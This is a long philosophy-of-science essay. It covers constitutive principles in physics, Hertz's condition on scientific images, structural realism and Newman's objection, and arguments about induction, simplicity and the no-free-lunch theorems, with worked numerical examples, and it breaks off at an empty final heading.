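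Special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, is a simple case. It seems evident that whether two events happen at the same time doesn't depend on who is observing. It also seems reasonable that the laws of nature are the same for everyone moving steadily. Suppose one of these laws gives the speed of light. If we keep our ordinary ideas about time and distance, someone chasing a flash of light at half its speed should find it moving away at half the usual rate, but if the law is the same for everyone, they should find it moving away at the full rate. Experiments supported the full rate, and Einstein gave up the idea that simultaneity is the same for everybody.

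Reichenbach admitted that a physicist could keep Euclid's geometry by saying that space is flat and that gravity bends light rays and distorts measuring rods in just the way that makes space look curved. But the physicist would then have to give up the normal way of drawing conclusions from measurements, which is at least as evident as Euclid's geometry. We can learn from experience that a set of principles is wrong without learning which one to drop.

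Reichenbach concluded that Kant had conflated two meanings of "a priori": true for all time, and *constitutive*, or helping to make up our concept of an object. He rejected the first and kept the second, although the philosopher Moritz Schlick soon persuaded him to speak of conventions instead.

Michael Friedman revived the earlier view in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). He thinks that each framework in physics has its own constitutive principles, without which scientists couldn't test its empirical laws, and that they can replace these principles in a scientific revolution.

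| | Newton | Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Euclid's geometry and the calculus | Riemann's geometry of curved spaces |
| Link to experience | the laws of motion | the equivalence principle |
| Empirical law | the law of gravitation | the field equations |

Newton's law of gravitation specifies how much bodies accelerate towards one another. But a passenger on a roundabout and a person standing beside it will disagree about what is accelerating, and we need Newton's laws of motion to determine whose measurements to use. Without the laws of motion, there would be no definite accelerations against which to check the law of gravitation. The equivalence principle has a similar role in Einstein's theory. It implies that a freely falling body follows the straightest path available, so we can use falling bodies to find out how space and time are curved.

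Followers of the philosopher W. V. Quine would say that these principles are just beliefs we are very reluctant to give up. Friedman replies that our reluctance doesn't matter. Few people before Einstein firmly believed that gravity was curvature, yet no one could state his field equations without Riemann's mathematics. This seems to me a good answer, because a law can depend on a principle for its meaning even if scientists are less sure of the principle than of many ordinary facts.

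But Friedman's principles can't do everything that Kant's were supposed to do. Kant could promise that nature would always conform to the categories because, on his view, we couldn't experience it any other way. If physicists can replace their principles, there are other ways to experience nature, and we can't promise that it will continue to fit the principles we have now. Friedman hopes that successive frameworks converge, and each has so far kept the old one as an approximation. Euclid's geometry still works well enough for surveyors, and Newton's laws for most spacecraft. Einstein's choice of Riemann's mathematics allowed him to predict how far starlight would bend, but had no effect on the bending itself.

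## Must a successful theory resemble its object?

Einstein manipulated symbols on paper to work out how far starlight would bend, and the symbols were nothing like starlight. Leibniz had already seen that an equation can express a circle without being round. In the nineteenth century two German physicists, Hermann von Helmholtz and his pupil Heinrich Hertz, asked how little our thoughts need to have in common with nature for us to predict it.

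### Helmholtz's signs

In *The Facts of Perception* (1878), Helmholtz concluded that sensations are "signs, not images". A blow on the eyeball makes us see light, and so does an electric current through the eye, although no light enters it. The same rays from the Sun feel warm to the skin and look bright to the eye, and physicists once took them for two different things. Unlike a statue, which must share something of its subject's shape, a sign needn't resemble what it stands for. It is enough that the same object, under the same conditions, always produces the same sign.

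Signs of this kind still let us discover laws. Suppose a berry forms a red pigment and sugar at the same time as it ripens. On Helmholtz's view, redness as we see it and sweetness as we taste it belong to our nervous system. But we will always find the two together, and so learn something true about the berry. Helmholtz did allow one real likeness in an earlier book, which Schiemann quotes in *The Loss of World in the Image*. Events happen together or one after another, and so do our sensations of them.

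One of Helmholtz's own examples raises a difficulty. If the same object always produces the same sign, different signs must have different causes, but the same sign may still have several. A mixture of red and blue-green light looks white, and so does a mixture of yellow and ultramarine. Through deep red glass, the first white looks red and the second almost vanishes, because the glass blocks both yellow and blue. Judging by sight alone, the same beginning has had two different results. The law that explains the difference concerns wavelengths, which we don't see.

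Hertz wrote that if we consider only what we can directly observe, we generally fail to find simple rules by which the same conditions always have the same results. He concluded that we have to suppose the world contains more than our senses show us (quoted in Khrennikov, 2023, *The Bild-conception for Scientific Theory Structuring in Classical and Quantum Physics*).

### Hertz's condition

Hertz died on New Year's Day 1894, aged 36, and his last book came out later that year. In its introduction, Hertz, in *Die Prinzipien der Mechanik* (*The Principles of Mechanics*), explained how we predict anything at all. We make images or symbols of things, and we make them so that whatever follows from the images in thought is always an image of what follows from the things in nature. (An "image" in this sense needn't look like anything.)

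We can write this as an equation. Let *s* be the present state of some thing and N(*s*) the state that nature produces next. *Die Modelldefinition von Heinrich Hertz*, a set of lecture slides, treats "is an image of" as a function *f*, which assigns an image to each state. If T is the step we take in thought, Hertz's condition is:

f(N(s)) = T(f(s))

On the left, we wait for the next step in nature and then form an image of the result. On the right, we form an image now and reason from it. If the two sides always agree, we can predict the result without waiting for it.

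If every cell in a dish of bacteria divides once an hour, one image of the dish is the number of cells, and the step in thought for each hour is to double it. Another image is the number of doublings needed to reach that many cells from a single cell, and the step is to add one.

| Hour | Image A: number of cells | Image B: number of doublings | Image C: digits in the number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
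| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 5 | 2 |

When there are 8 cells, image A takes us from 8 to 16. Image B takes us from 3 to 4, which is how it represents 16 cells. Both images satisfy the condition at every step, though we multiply in A and add in B. The bacteria copy their DNA and split, without doing either calculation.

Image C, which records only how many digits the number has, fails. The count stays at one in the first hour and rises from one to two in the second, so no rule can take us from each image to the next. Someone who could see only the count would be in the position Hertz described, and could find a rule by supposing that a hidden number determined the count.

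Hertz said that the condition can be satisfied only if nature and our minds agree in certain ways. He added that "[e]xperience teaches us that the requirement can be satisfied", and concluded that the agreement exists. This argument is much more modest than the rationalists'. It shows that nature and our minds have agreed so far, and Hertz didn't claim that they had to. Later in the introduction, he warned that experience can destroy what comes from experience.

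As long as the present state determines the next one, and each state has its own image, some rule T will always satisfy the equation. The rule could just be a list of every image next to the image that follows it. But the list might be endless, and we would have to watch everything happen before we could write it down. We can predict the bacteria because "double it" can replace the list. So the agreement that Hertz found in experience is partly a match between nature and our abilities, since some of nature's steps, in the respects we have pictured, follow a rule short enough for us to use.

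### Choosing among images

Several images can satisfy the condition, so Hertz needed a way to choose among them. He first required an image to be *permissible*, meaning that it does not contradict the laws of thought. An image is *correct* if it satisfies the condition. Of two correct images, the more *appropriate* is the more distinct one, meaning the one that captures more of the object's essential relations. If they are equally distinct, the simpler one is more appropriate.

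The bacteria illustrate this too. An image that records only whether the number of cells is odd or even is correct, because twice any number is even, but it tells us very little. Another image might add to every cell an invisible spirit who orders it to divide. This image predicts as well as image A, but the spirit adds nothing to the predictions. Hertz called such superfluous parts *empty relations*. He thought we could never remove all of them, because images depend partly on how the minds that make them picture things.

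He held that we can decide once and for all whether an image is permissible, but can decide whether it is correct only as far as present experience goes. People may still disagree about whether it is appropriate, since one image can be better in one respect and another in a different one.

Hertz wanted a better image of mechanics because he found the treatment of force in the usual one confused. When we whirl a stone on a string, our hand pulls it inwards, and people say that the stone pulls back with a "centrifugal force". But if this force is only the stone's inertia, we have counted the inertia twice, once as mass and again as force. Hertz suspected that such confusion explains why people ask about the real nature of force but never about the real nature of velocity. He thought they would stop asking once someone removed the contradictions, even if they learned no more facts about force.

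So Hertz based his own mechanics on space, time and mass alone. Where others saw forces, he supposed hidden masses connected to the visible ones. Eisenthal (2018), in *Mechanics without Mechanisms*, illustrates how hidden motion could pass for a force with a closed box that has a spinning gyroscope fixed inside it. The box resists certain movements, as if something outside were acting on it. But Hertz didn't say what hidden masses would account for even simple cases. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann tried and failed to find some, and complained that the theory was of purely academic interest until somebody did.

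Eisenthal thinks this complaint misses the purpose of the hidden masses. Hertz counted two systems as models of each other if equations of the same form describe them, as they do a weight on a spring and a pendulum making small swings. He argued that if there can be hidden masses, all we can know about natural systems is that the systems we describe in mechanics are models of them. He compared the agreement between mind and nature to the agreement between two such models.

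This comparison works for prediction, but it leaves out the person who uses the model. Nordmann notes in *The Mechanics of Representation and the Problem of Life* that the relation is symmetrical. If the pendulum is a model of the spring, the spring is equally a model of the pendulum, yet neither knows anything about the other. A match of structure gives us knowledge only if somebody uses one side of it to find out about the other.

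Commentators disagree about how much of the world Hertz thought we could know. Schiemann sees a loss of truth, because only the results of a theory connect with things, not its concepts and laws. Hüttemann, in *Pluralism and the Hypothetical in Heinrich Hertz's Philosophy of Science*, replies that Hertz expected evidence to settle on a single image eventually. Hertz's own experiments on electric waves had, after all, decided between rival theories of electricity. He also thought that some relations in our images correspond to relations in things. In lectures of 1884, he said that we may have added the diameter of a gas atom ourselves, but that it lets us connect the gas's internal friction with how well it conducts heat and how it refracts light, and that this connection can be right or wrong.

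Hüttemann's reading fits what Hertz hoped for, although the condition does not guarantee it. It is also hard to know in advance which parts of an image represent nothing real. The diameter turned out to be less imaginary than Hertz supposed, since physicists can now estimate the sizes of atoms in several independent ways.

### What survived the ether

Hertz once wrote that "Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations", and the history of optics gives some support to this way of thinking. In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in the ether, an elastic substance that was supposed to fill all space. He worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Suppose that light strikes the glass at an angle *i* from the perpendicular and continues inside at an angle *r*. The light can vibrate at right angles to the plane in which it travels, or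 within that plane. Apart from a possible minus sign, the ratio of the reflected amplitude to the incoming one is:

- at right angles to the plane: sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)
- within the plane: tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

In a certain dense glass, light that arrives at 60° continues at 30°. The first ratio is then sin 30° / sin 90°, or one half. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects a quarter of the light that vibrates at right angles to the plane. The second ratio is zero because its denominator, tan 90°, is infinite, so the glass reflects none of the light that vibrates within the plane. Both results are right, although there is no elastic ether. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory keeps the same equations, but light now consists of changing electric and magnetic fields, and Fresnel's amplitudes become the strengths of electric fields.

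In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), Henri Poincaré argued that theories seem to collapse one after another only if we look at their images of things, such as the ether. He thought that the relations expressed by their equations survive, and that these relations are all we can know of the things.

Pierre Duhem, another French physicist, went part of the way with him in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He thought that a theory classifies experimental laws and doesn't explain them. But he also thought that as theories improve they approach a *natural classification*, in which the order of our laws reflects a real order among things. Successful prediction persuaded him of this. In 1818 Siméon Denis Poisson had deduced from Fresnel's theory that there should be a bright spot in the centre of the shadow of a small round screen. This seemed absurd, but François Arago looked for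 the spot and found it. Duhem thought it would be extraordinary for an arrangement we had made only for convenience to get such a thing right. He admitted that no physicist could prove the point by the methods of physics, but he didn't think physicists could help believing it. (Others think that theories succeed because scientists have discarded the failures.)

In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall used the optical case to defend *structural realism*. He wanted to accommodate two arguments. The first is that the success of science would be a miracle if our theories weren't at least roughly true. The second is that successful past theories described things that don't exist, so we should expect the same of ours. Worrall concluded that we should believe what our best theories imply about structure, but not what they imply about the nature of the things that have it. Fresnel, for example, correctly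 described how the vibrations in light are related, even though he was wrong about what vibrates.

Worrall recognised that this example is unusually simple. Old equations more often survive only as approximations, as Newton's do in Einstein's theory. The philosopher Stathis Psillos added that Fresnel was right about more than structure, for instance that light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. We also can't predict anything from the equations alone. To get from "one half" to "a quarter of the light", we had to know that the square of the amplitude gives the brightness.

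### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell came close to saying that we can know only the structure of things. He thought that we are directly aware of our own perceptions and can infer little about their causes except their structure. Like Helmholtz, he assumed that different perceptions have different causes.

By Russell's definition, two relations have the same structure if we can pair off the things in one with the things in the other so that the first relation holds between two things exactly when the second holds between their partners. For example, "is the mother of" in a family line of four women has the same structure as "is next above" in a stack of four plates.

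In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman, who later taught Alan Turing, showed that this makes knowledge of structure almost worthless:

1. Suppose that all we know about some unobserved things is that *there is* a relation among them with a certain structure.
2. In logic, any collection of ordered pairs counts as a relation. The things in a pair need have nothing to do with each other.
3. Take any things you like, as long as there are enough of them. Assign one to each place in the structure.
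4. Collect the pairs that the structure calls for. These pairs are a relation with exactly that structure.
5. So there was bound to be such a relation, whatever the things are like.
6. So we have learned nothing about them except that there are enough of them.

Suppose that four unobserved things are a spoon, the Moon, an oak and a wig. A physicist says that they form a chain, with the first related to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth. A rival says that they form a ring, and someone else says that one of them is related to each of the other three.

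| Structure | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Chain | spoon–Moon, Moon–oak, oak–wig |
| Ring | spoon–Moon, Moon–oak, oak–wig, wig–spoon |
| One to three | spoon–Moon, spoon–oak, spoon–wig |

All three relations exist, so all three physicists are right. There are 65,536 relations among any four things, and 24 of them are chains of this kind. The physicists could be wrong only about the number of things. If they had claimed that there was a chain of five, they would have been wrong because there are only four things.

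Russell conceded at once, writing to Newman that he hadn't really meant to say that we know nothing about the physical world except its structure. He had been assuming that physical events are related in space and time to our perceptions, as our perceptions are to one another.

Hertz's condition escapes the objection because it requires more than the existence of some relation among the states of the dish. N takes each state to the *next* one, and *f* depends on what we count under a microscope. If the next count is wrong, we can't make the image fit by choosing a different collection of pairs. The hidden masses are more vulnerable to the objection, because Hertz thought we could know them only as parts of some model that works.

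### Four ways of saying more

One response to Newman is to consider only *natural* relations, and to exclude arbitrary collections such as the one that links the spoon to the Moon. The claim that some natural relation forms a chain among the four things could easily be false. But to make this claim we have to know that nature has privileged relations, and structure can't tell us that. Newman had considered this way out and saw the difficulty. It also makes match of structure depend on match of kinds, so we would need some reason to think that our theories had found the right relations. (Which relations or properties are natural is a problem for induction too.)

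Other structural realists tie the structure to what we observe, using a device that Frank Ramsey invented in 1929. They keep the words in a theory that stand for observable things, and replace each of the others with "something". For example, one theory might be that lightning causes a hidden event, which causes a second, which causes thunder. In Ramsey's version, there is some relation, and there are some two things, such that the flash has the relation to the first thing, the first has it to the second, and the second has it to the thunder. This implies that there is a flash and thunder, but any two electrons on the far side of the galaxy can serve as the hidden events, because we can define the relation as whatever set of pairs we need.

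William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman concluded in 1985 that if any theory's observable consequences are true, Ramsey's version of the theory is also true, provided there are enough things in the world. Someone who wanted only reliable predictions could accept that, but Worrall wanted to explain *why* the predictions are reliable. Saying that they are reliable and that the world contains enough things doesn't explain this.

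Russell's own correction seems more promising. We know from experience what it is for one event to come before another or to be near it. If we say that the first hidden event came after the flash, before the thunder and somewhere between the cloud and our ears, we rule out most pairs of electrons. We are then claiming to know more than structure, namely *which* relation holds among the hidden events. Kant would have asked how we know that time applies to anything beyond experience. But when a geologist says that one layer of rock formed before another, "before" seems to mean just what it means when we say that breakfast comes before lunch.

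James Ladyman and Don Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), say that the structure of the world includes what *would* happen in other circumstances. This also rules out the arbitrary pairs. If the hidden events cause the thunder, then without them there would have been no thunder, whereas removing the oak would make no difference to Newton's wig. But we must then know what would have happened in cases that didn't occur. Experiments give us evidence about this only if we can generalise from them, and Hume asked what entitles us to do so.

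Only Ramsey's response leaves us knowing nothing but structure, and it leaves us knowing hardly anything beyond our observations. Worrall's optical case can survive this, because Fresnel's equations told physicists how measurable amounts of light were related, and that was never trivial. But it seems wrong to say that structure is *all* we know of the rest.

### How much likeness does prediction need?

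To predict something, we need an image that satisfies Hertz's condition in the respects we care about, accurately enough and in the circumstances we will meet. This is a real match of structure that many images, such as image C, lack. But the match can be very limited. Fresnel's equations treat glass as smooth and continuous, ignoring its atoms, yet they work well for windows. The steps in our reasoning also don't have to correspond to anything that happens between the beginning and the end of the process. Feynman's three versions of the law of gravitation predict the same orbit through different calculations.

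What correct images have in common depends on what we measure and how often, so it doesn't give us a single structure to call nature's own. We can translate images A and B into each other, and both give the same order of states. That order belongs to the bacteria, but it is the order we find if we count cells once an hour. If we weighed the dish every minute, or recorded the position of each cell, we would need different images, and these would have a different structure in common. All of these structures are really there, and we can learn much more from some than from others, but successful prediction doesn't show that any one of them is more nature's own than the rest.

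We also can't tell from an image's success so far how long it will keep working. In a real dish, the bacteria start to run out of food and divide more slowly. Doubling the count then gives the wrong answer, and so does adding one to the number of doublings.

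## Must nature be uniform or simple for induction to work?

While the bacteria still have plenty of food, we can't tell from their numbers that they will ever stop doubling. To predict the next count we have to generalise from the earlier ones, and Hume could find no argument that justifies this. John Stuart Mill thought that a very general fact about nature justifies it. In 1843 he said, roughly, that what happens once will happen again whenever the circumstances are similar enough. This is the principle of the *uniformity of nature*.

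Mill treated an induction as an argument with an unstated premise. "John, Peter and many others have died, so everyone will" becomes valid if we add that what is true of John and Peter in this respect is true of everyone. To justify that premise, we need another, and Mill held that the last one we reach is always the uniformity of nature.

He also held that we know the principle from experience. We first learn that fire burns and water drowns, and only much later conclude that everything in nature follows laws. But that conclusion is an induction, so by Mill's own account it needs the uniformity of nature as a premise. Mill saw the difficulty and answered that a general premise never proves an argument's conclusion, but only states something that must be true if the proof is good. Even so, we need a reason to think nature is uniform in cases we haven't observed, and its uniformity in observed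 cases gives us one only if induction already works.

Even if we grant the principle, we can't tell from it what to expect, because we still don't know which cases are similar enough. For centuries Europeans saw only white swans, and they were wrong to conclude that all swans are white. But a chemist who melts a new substance once, carefully, is usually right to expect the next sample to melt at the same temperature. Mill used examples like these and admitted that nobody had explained why one case is sometimes enough when thousands are sometimes too few.

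Elliott Sober thinks the search for a single principle was a mistake. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), he accuses Hume of moving from "every induction needs some assumption" to "there is some assumption that every induction needs". This is like inferring that someone is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother. A chemist assumes something about pure substances, and a birdwatcher assumes something about plumage. But each assumption needs support from another induction, which has its own assumptions, so Mill's circle is replaced by an endless regress. Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling because we can at least test the small assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter, though they agree that it is much closer to how scientists argue.

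### A world without laws

In "The Order of Nature" (1878), Peirce asked what a world with no uniformities would be like. A law of the form "every A is B" excludes anything that is A but not B, so a world without laws would contain every combination of characters. Suppose there are just five characters: hard, sweet, fragrant, green and bright. A thing can have or lack each one, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the lawless world would contain 32 objects, one for each. One would be hard, sweet, fragrant and green but not bright, another would be bright and nothing else, and so on. Peirce remarked that nothing more systematic could be imagined.

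He then argued that the idea of such a world contradicts itself, because things always have more characters than those on the list. Any group of things shares some character that nothing else has. For any two things, A and B, everything else has the character of being neither A nor B, so only A and B share the absence of that character. The same argument works for a group of any size.

This has a surprising consequence for similarity. We can group five things in 32 ways, if we count the group with no members:

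| Members in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Each group has its own character. Any two of the five things are together in exactly eight groups, since each of the other three may be in or out, so any two share exactly eight characters. If the five are two swans, a teapot, a comet and a sneeze, the swans have no more in common with each other than either has with the teapot. Every other world of five things has the same pattern, so if all characters count equally, no world is more orderly than another of the same size.

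Anyone who objects that "being neither A nor B" isn't a proper character is saying that some characters count more than others, which is what Peirce wanted to show. He thought we could speak of more or less order only relative to what a creature can perceive and do. To a polyp, a small water animal that notices very little, our world is almost pure chance.

### Five dead poets

The same abundance of characters makes it easy to find patterns that mean nothing. Peirce took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary and listed their ages at death: 48, 70, 84, 48 and 45. He found that they have these features in common:

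- The difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. (For 70 it is 7, and 7 = 2 × 3 + 1.)
- The first digit raised to the power of the second also leaves a remainder of 1. (For 84, 8⁴ is 4,096, which is one more than 4,095.)
- The prime factors, together with 1, add up to a multiple of 3. (For 45 they are 3, 3 and 5, and with the 1 they make 12.)

Nobody would expect the next poet to oblige. Keats, who died at 25, fails all three tests.

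Peirce concluded that we should choose which trait to count before looking at the sample. If we find the trait only afterwards, it is a suggestion that we have to test on a new sample. He also wanted us to draw the sample at random, and thought Mill had overlooked both conditions. By his formula, if we draw 100 beans at random from a very large bag, the proportion of black beans in the sample will be within about 13 percentage points of the proportion in the bag at least 99 times in 100. This holds whether all the beans are black or half are white, so we don't have to assume that the bag is uniform.

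That is a real advance on Mill, but it works only when we can sample from the whole collection, as with a bag of beans. A random sample must give every bean a chance of being drawn, and we can't draw beans that will grow next year. Choosing the character in advance doesn't help either if we choose a bad one.

### Grue

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a property, *grue*, that is unsuited to induction. Given some future date *t*, a thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so our evidence that all emeralds are grue seems just as good as our evidence that they are all green. But if they are all grue, the ones we first examine after *t* will be blue.

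Nobody believes this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but the definition of green can mention one too. *Bleen* things are those that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. We can recognise green without knowing the date, but that is a fact about our eyes, and we still need a reason to expect that emeralds first examined after *t* will be green.

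We can't use Mill's principle to choose between green and grue, because nature will be uniform in respect of green if new emeralds are green, and in respect of grue if they are blue. Peirce's rule about choosing characters in advance doesn't exclude grue either, since Goodman defined it before *t* and we can go on checking emeralds against it. Goodman answered that we should generalise with the words that people have used successfully in past generalisations. This describes our practice well, but if we trust the practice because it has succeeded, we are using induction again.

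### Averaging over every possible world

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that in one sense no rule of prediction does better on the whole than any other across all the ways the world could be. This "no-free-lunch theorem" concerns methods by which computers learn from data, but it applies to any fixed rule for going from observed cases to unobserved ones.

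Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with a bowl of oatmeal, which each morning is either tasty (T) or not (N). Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. Suppose we have tasted the first two bowls and want to predict the third. One rule predicts that the third bowl will be like the second, and the other predicts the opposite.

| First two mornings | Third morning | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
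|---|---|---|---|
| TT | T | right | wrong |
| TT | N | wrong | right |
| TN | T | wrong | right |
| TN | N | right | wrong |
| NT | T | right | wrong |
| NT | N | wrong | right |
| NN | T | wrong | right |
| NN | N | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight histories, and so is any other rule we could devise. Whatever happened on the first two mornings, two histories remain, one with a tasty third bowl and one without. A rule makes the same prediction in both, so it is right in exactly one.

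Researchers often choose among methods by testing them on data they have set aside and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors. Wolpert showed that, averaged over all possibilities, keeping the one that makes the *most* errors works just as well.

This apparent mathematical proof of Hume's conclusion depends on giving every history equal weight. Under that weighting, the next bowl has a one-half chance of being tasty, whether the previous two or the previous thousand were tasty. Weighting the histories equally assumes from the start that past mornings give no evidence about future ones. Peirce made this point in 1878, when he wrote that reasoning from the past to the future is "absolutely worthless" if we treat every arrangement of nature as equally probable.

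We could also give equal weight to each possible *number* of tasty mornings, so that none, one, two and three each get a quarter. The history TTT gets the whole quarter for three. Three histories have two tasty mornings, so TTN gets a third of a quarter, or 1/12. After two tasty bowls, a third tasty one is then three times as likely as not, so its chance is 3/4. Both weightings look impartial, but they give different chances for the third bowl. Peirce thought that the chance of one arrangement of nature over another would mean something only "if universes were as plenty as blackberries" and we could draw a few from a bag.

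Wolpert replies in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) that other weightings favour some rules over others, but that, loosely speaking, as many of them favour any given rule over its rival as favour the rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only raises the same problem again, because counting the weightings equally needs a justification too. They seem to be right, since anyone who claims that all rules are equally good on average has to justify how they take the average.

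A weaker result holds without any weights. For any rule that goes from data alone to predictions, there is a possible world in which it does badly and some other rule does well. For example, if tasty and tasteless bowls alternate, "same as yesterday" always fails and "opposite of yesterday" always succeeds. So no rule works well in every possible world, and how well ours works depends on what the world is like. This doesn't come close to showing that ours works badly in the actual world.

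### If anything works, this will

Two arguments for using a rule of induction are meant to assume nothing about which world we are in. Hans Reichenbach set out the first in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He compared us to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

His rule is very simple. If *m* of the first *n* cases have had some feature, we estimate that the same fraction, *m*/*n*, will have it in the long run. If there is a long-run frequency, then by definition, as *n* grows, the fraction eventually stays within any margin of it we choose, however narrow. Since that fraction is our estimate, the estimate eventually stays within the margin too. If there is no long-run frequency, no method could find one, so we lose nothing by using the rule.

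The argument is valid, but it supports far too many rules. Consider a rule that estimates 99 per cent for the first billion cases, whatever happens in them, and then switches to *m*/*n*. It also reaches the right value eventually, if there is one. We could replace 99 with any other number, so for any estimate, however silly, some rule with the same guarantee gives that estimate today. Juhl calls this a central problem for the argument, and considers whether it would help to require that a rule reach the truth as fast as possible.

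In *On Vindicating Induction*, Wesley Salmon tried to eliminate the rivals in a different way, by requiring that an estimate not change merely because we describe the same facts in different words. Suppose we have drawn ten balls, four of them red. A cautious rule might add one imaginary ball to each category before working out the fraction. If we sort the balls into red and not red, the rule gives (4 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 5/12, for red. If we sort the same balls into red, blue and green, it gives (4 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 5/13. Reichenbach's rule gives 4/10 in both cases.

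This requirement is attractive, but Reichenbach's rule fails once we allow the predicate "grue". All the emeralds so far have been both green and grue, so by the rule we should expect 100 per cent of each in the long run, which is impossible once we are examining new emeralds after *t*. Salmon had to restrict the rule to suitable predicates, so an argument that was supposed to work whatever the world is like now depends on our knowing which predicates are suitable.

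### Fewer changes of mind

The second argument concerns the preference for simple hypotheses, often called *Ockham's razor*. Kevin Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, thinks most defences of it assume the truth is probably simple, which is what they are supposed to prove. He says a preference that always points to the simple answer can't indicate the truth, any more than a thermometer stuck on one reading can indicate the temperature. But it might still help us find the truth.

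Suppose a machine emits particles at irregular intervals. We know it will eventually stop, but not when, and we want to know how many particles it will emit in all. It has emitted two so far. The simplest answer is two, and someone who follows Ockham's razor gives that answer until a third particle appears. Someone bolder says three straight away.

If no more particles come, the bold person must eventually go back to two. Otherwise there would be a possible world, the one with exactly two particles, in which they were wrong for ever. But the third particle might arrive just after they have gone back, and then they have to change their mind again. If both of them simply go by the count after that, the most changes of mind that each could need from now on are as follows:

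| Particles in all | Saying two | Saying three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

The bold answer adds an extra change of mind in every row. Kelly compares the razor to a small-town local telling every lost driver to take the motorway. The advice is good even though the local doesn't know where any of the drivers live, and even if the motorway at first leads them away from home.

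Kelly (2007) proves a general version of this in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*. The "effects" we count can be particles, or the terms in an equation that describes a curve, where we may miss a slight bend until we measure more precisely. A method may also give no answer until it has more data. Among the methods that are certain to reach the truth eventually, some never guess more effects than they have seen and never give up the simplest answer while it remains the simplest. These are exactly the methods with the best worst-case record for every possible number of effects still to come. The record includes how many false answers a method gives, and how often and how late it changes its answer.

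The theorem doesn't require nature to be simple. Even if there are a thousand particles, following the razor avoids unnecessary changes of mind on the way to that count. But the theorem compares worst cases, not averages. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that another particle will appear soon, and a 30 per cent chance that none ever will. On average, someone who predicts one more particle will change their mind 0.3 times as a result, while someone who keeps to the current count will do so 0.7 times. Kelly acknowledges that to show the razor also does better on average, we would have to assume that the simple answer is at least as likely as not.

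The theorem also doesn't tell us to believe that there will be only two particles. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that it gives us no confidence in what simple theories say about the world. This is a serious limitation in practice. An engineer who relies on a simple law of how steel behaves needs the law to be right about the bridge being built, but the theorem shows only that giving up the law after a collapse would be an efficient way to learn.

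The argument does assume something about nature, namely that the number of effects is finite. If there might be infinitely many, no method is certain to reach the truth.

The theorem is less vulnerable to grue than Reichenbach's rule was, but it isn't immune. Kelly shows that which answer counts as simplest doesn't depend on how we code the data, so we can record either "green" or "grue". But it does depend on the question. Suppose that *t* is still to come, and that newly found emeralds may change colour any finite number of times. If we ask how often they will change between green and blue, the simplest answer is "never", and we expect green emeralds after *t*. If we ask how often they will change between grue and bleen, the simplest answer is again "never", but we expect blue emeralds after *t*. The theorem doesn't determine which question we should ask.

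### Short descriptions

Perhaps we can define simplicity in a way that doesn't depend on our questions. Leibniz came close in 1686. He said that however God had made the world, it would have followed *some* rule, just as some curve always passes through dots scattered at random on a page. But if the rule is extremely complicated, he added, we call what follows it irregular. The mathematician Hermann Weyl concluded in a 1932 lecture that "the notion of law becomes empty when an arbitrary complication is permitted" (quoted in Chaitin 2002, *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity*). So the claim that nature obeys laws has content only if the laws are fairly simple.

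Chaitin makes this precise by treating a theory as a computer program that prints our observations. We have understood something if the program is much shorter than the observations, because "understanding is compression", but a program as long as the observations might as well be a copy of them. For example, a short program can print a million digits of alternating 0s and 1s, but printing the results of a million coin tosses will almost certainly take a program about a million digits long.

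Counting shows that few strings can be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* zeros and ones. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten digits shorter than these strings, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten digits. Anyone who gives all strings equal weight is therefore nearly certain that the world has no pattern worth finding, which is why no rule could do well in the oatmeal example. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for giving more weight to compressible data and offer a method that performs well wherever there is structure of this kind.

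But the length of a program depends on the programming language. One language could use a single symbol for an instruction that takes thousands of symbols in another. Chaitin lists the choice of language among the theory's hidden assumptions, and grants that it is debatable whether the choice matters much. The usual defence is that we can write a program in one language that translates from the other. Switching languages then adds at most the length of the translator, which hardly matters when the data is long enough.

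Kelly finds this "scant comfort", because the translator can be as long as we like. Given any two theories, we can invent a language in which the longer one becomes the shorter. In a language with the words "grue" and "bleen", "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" is in ours. We can use the theory to measure how well a language fits some data, but not to choose a language before we have the data.

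### The kind of match that induction needs

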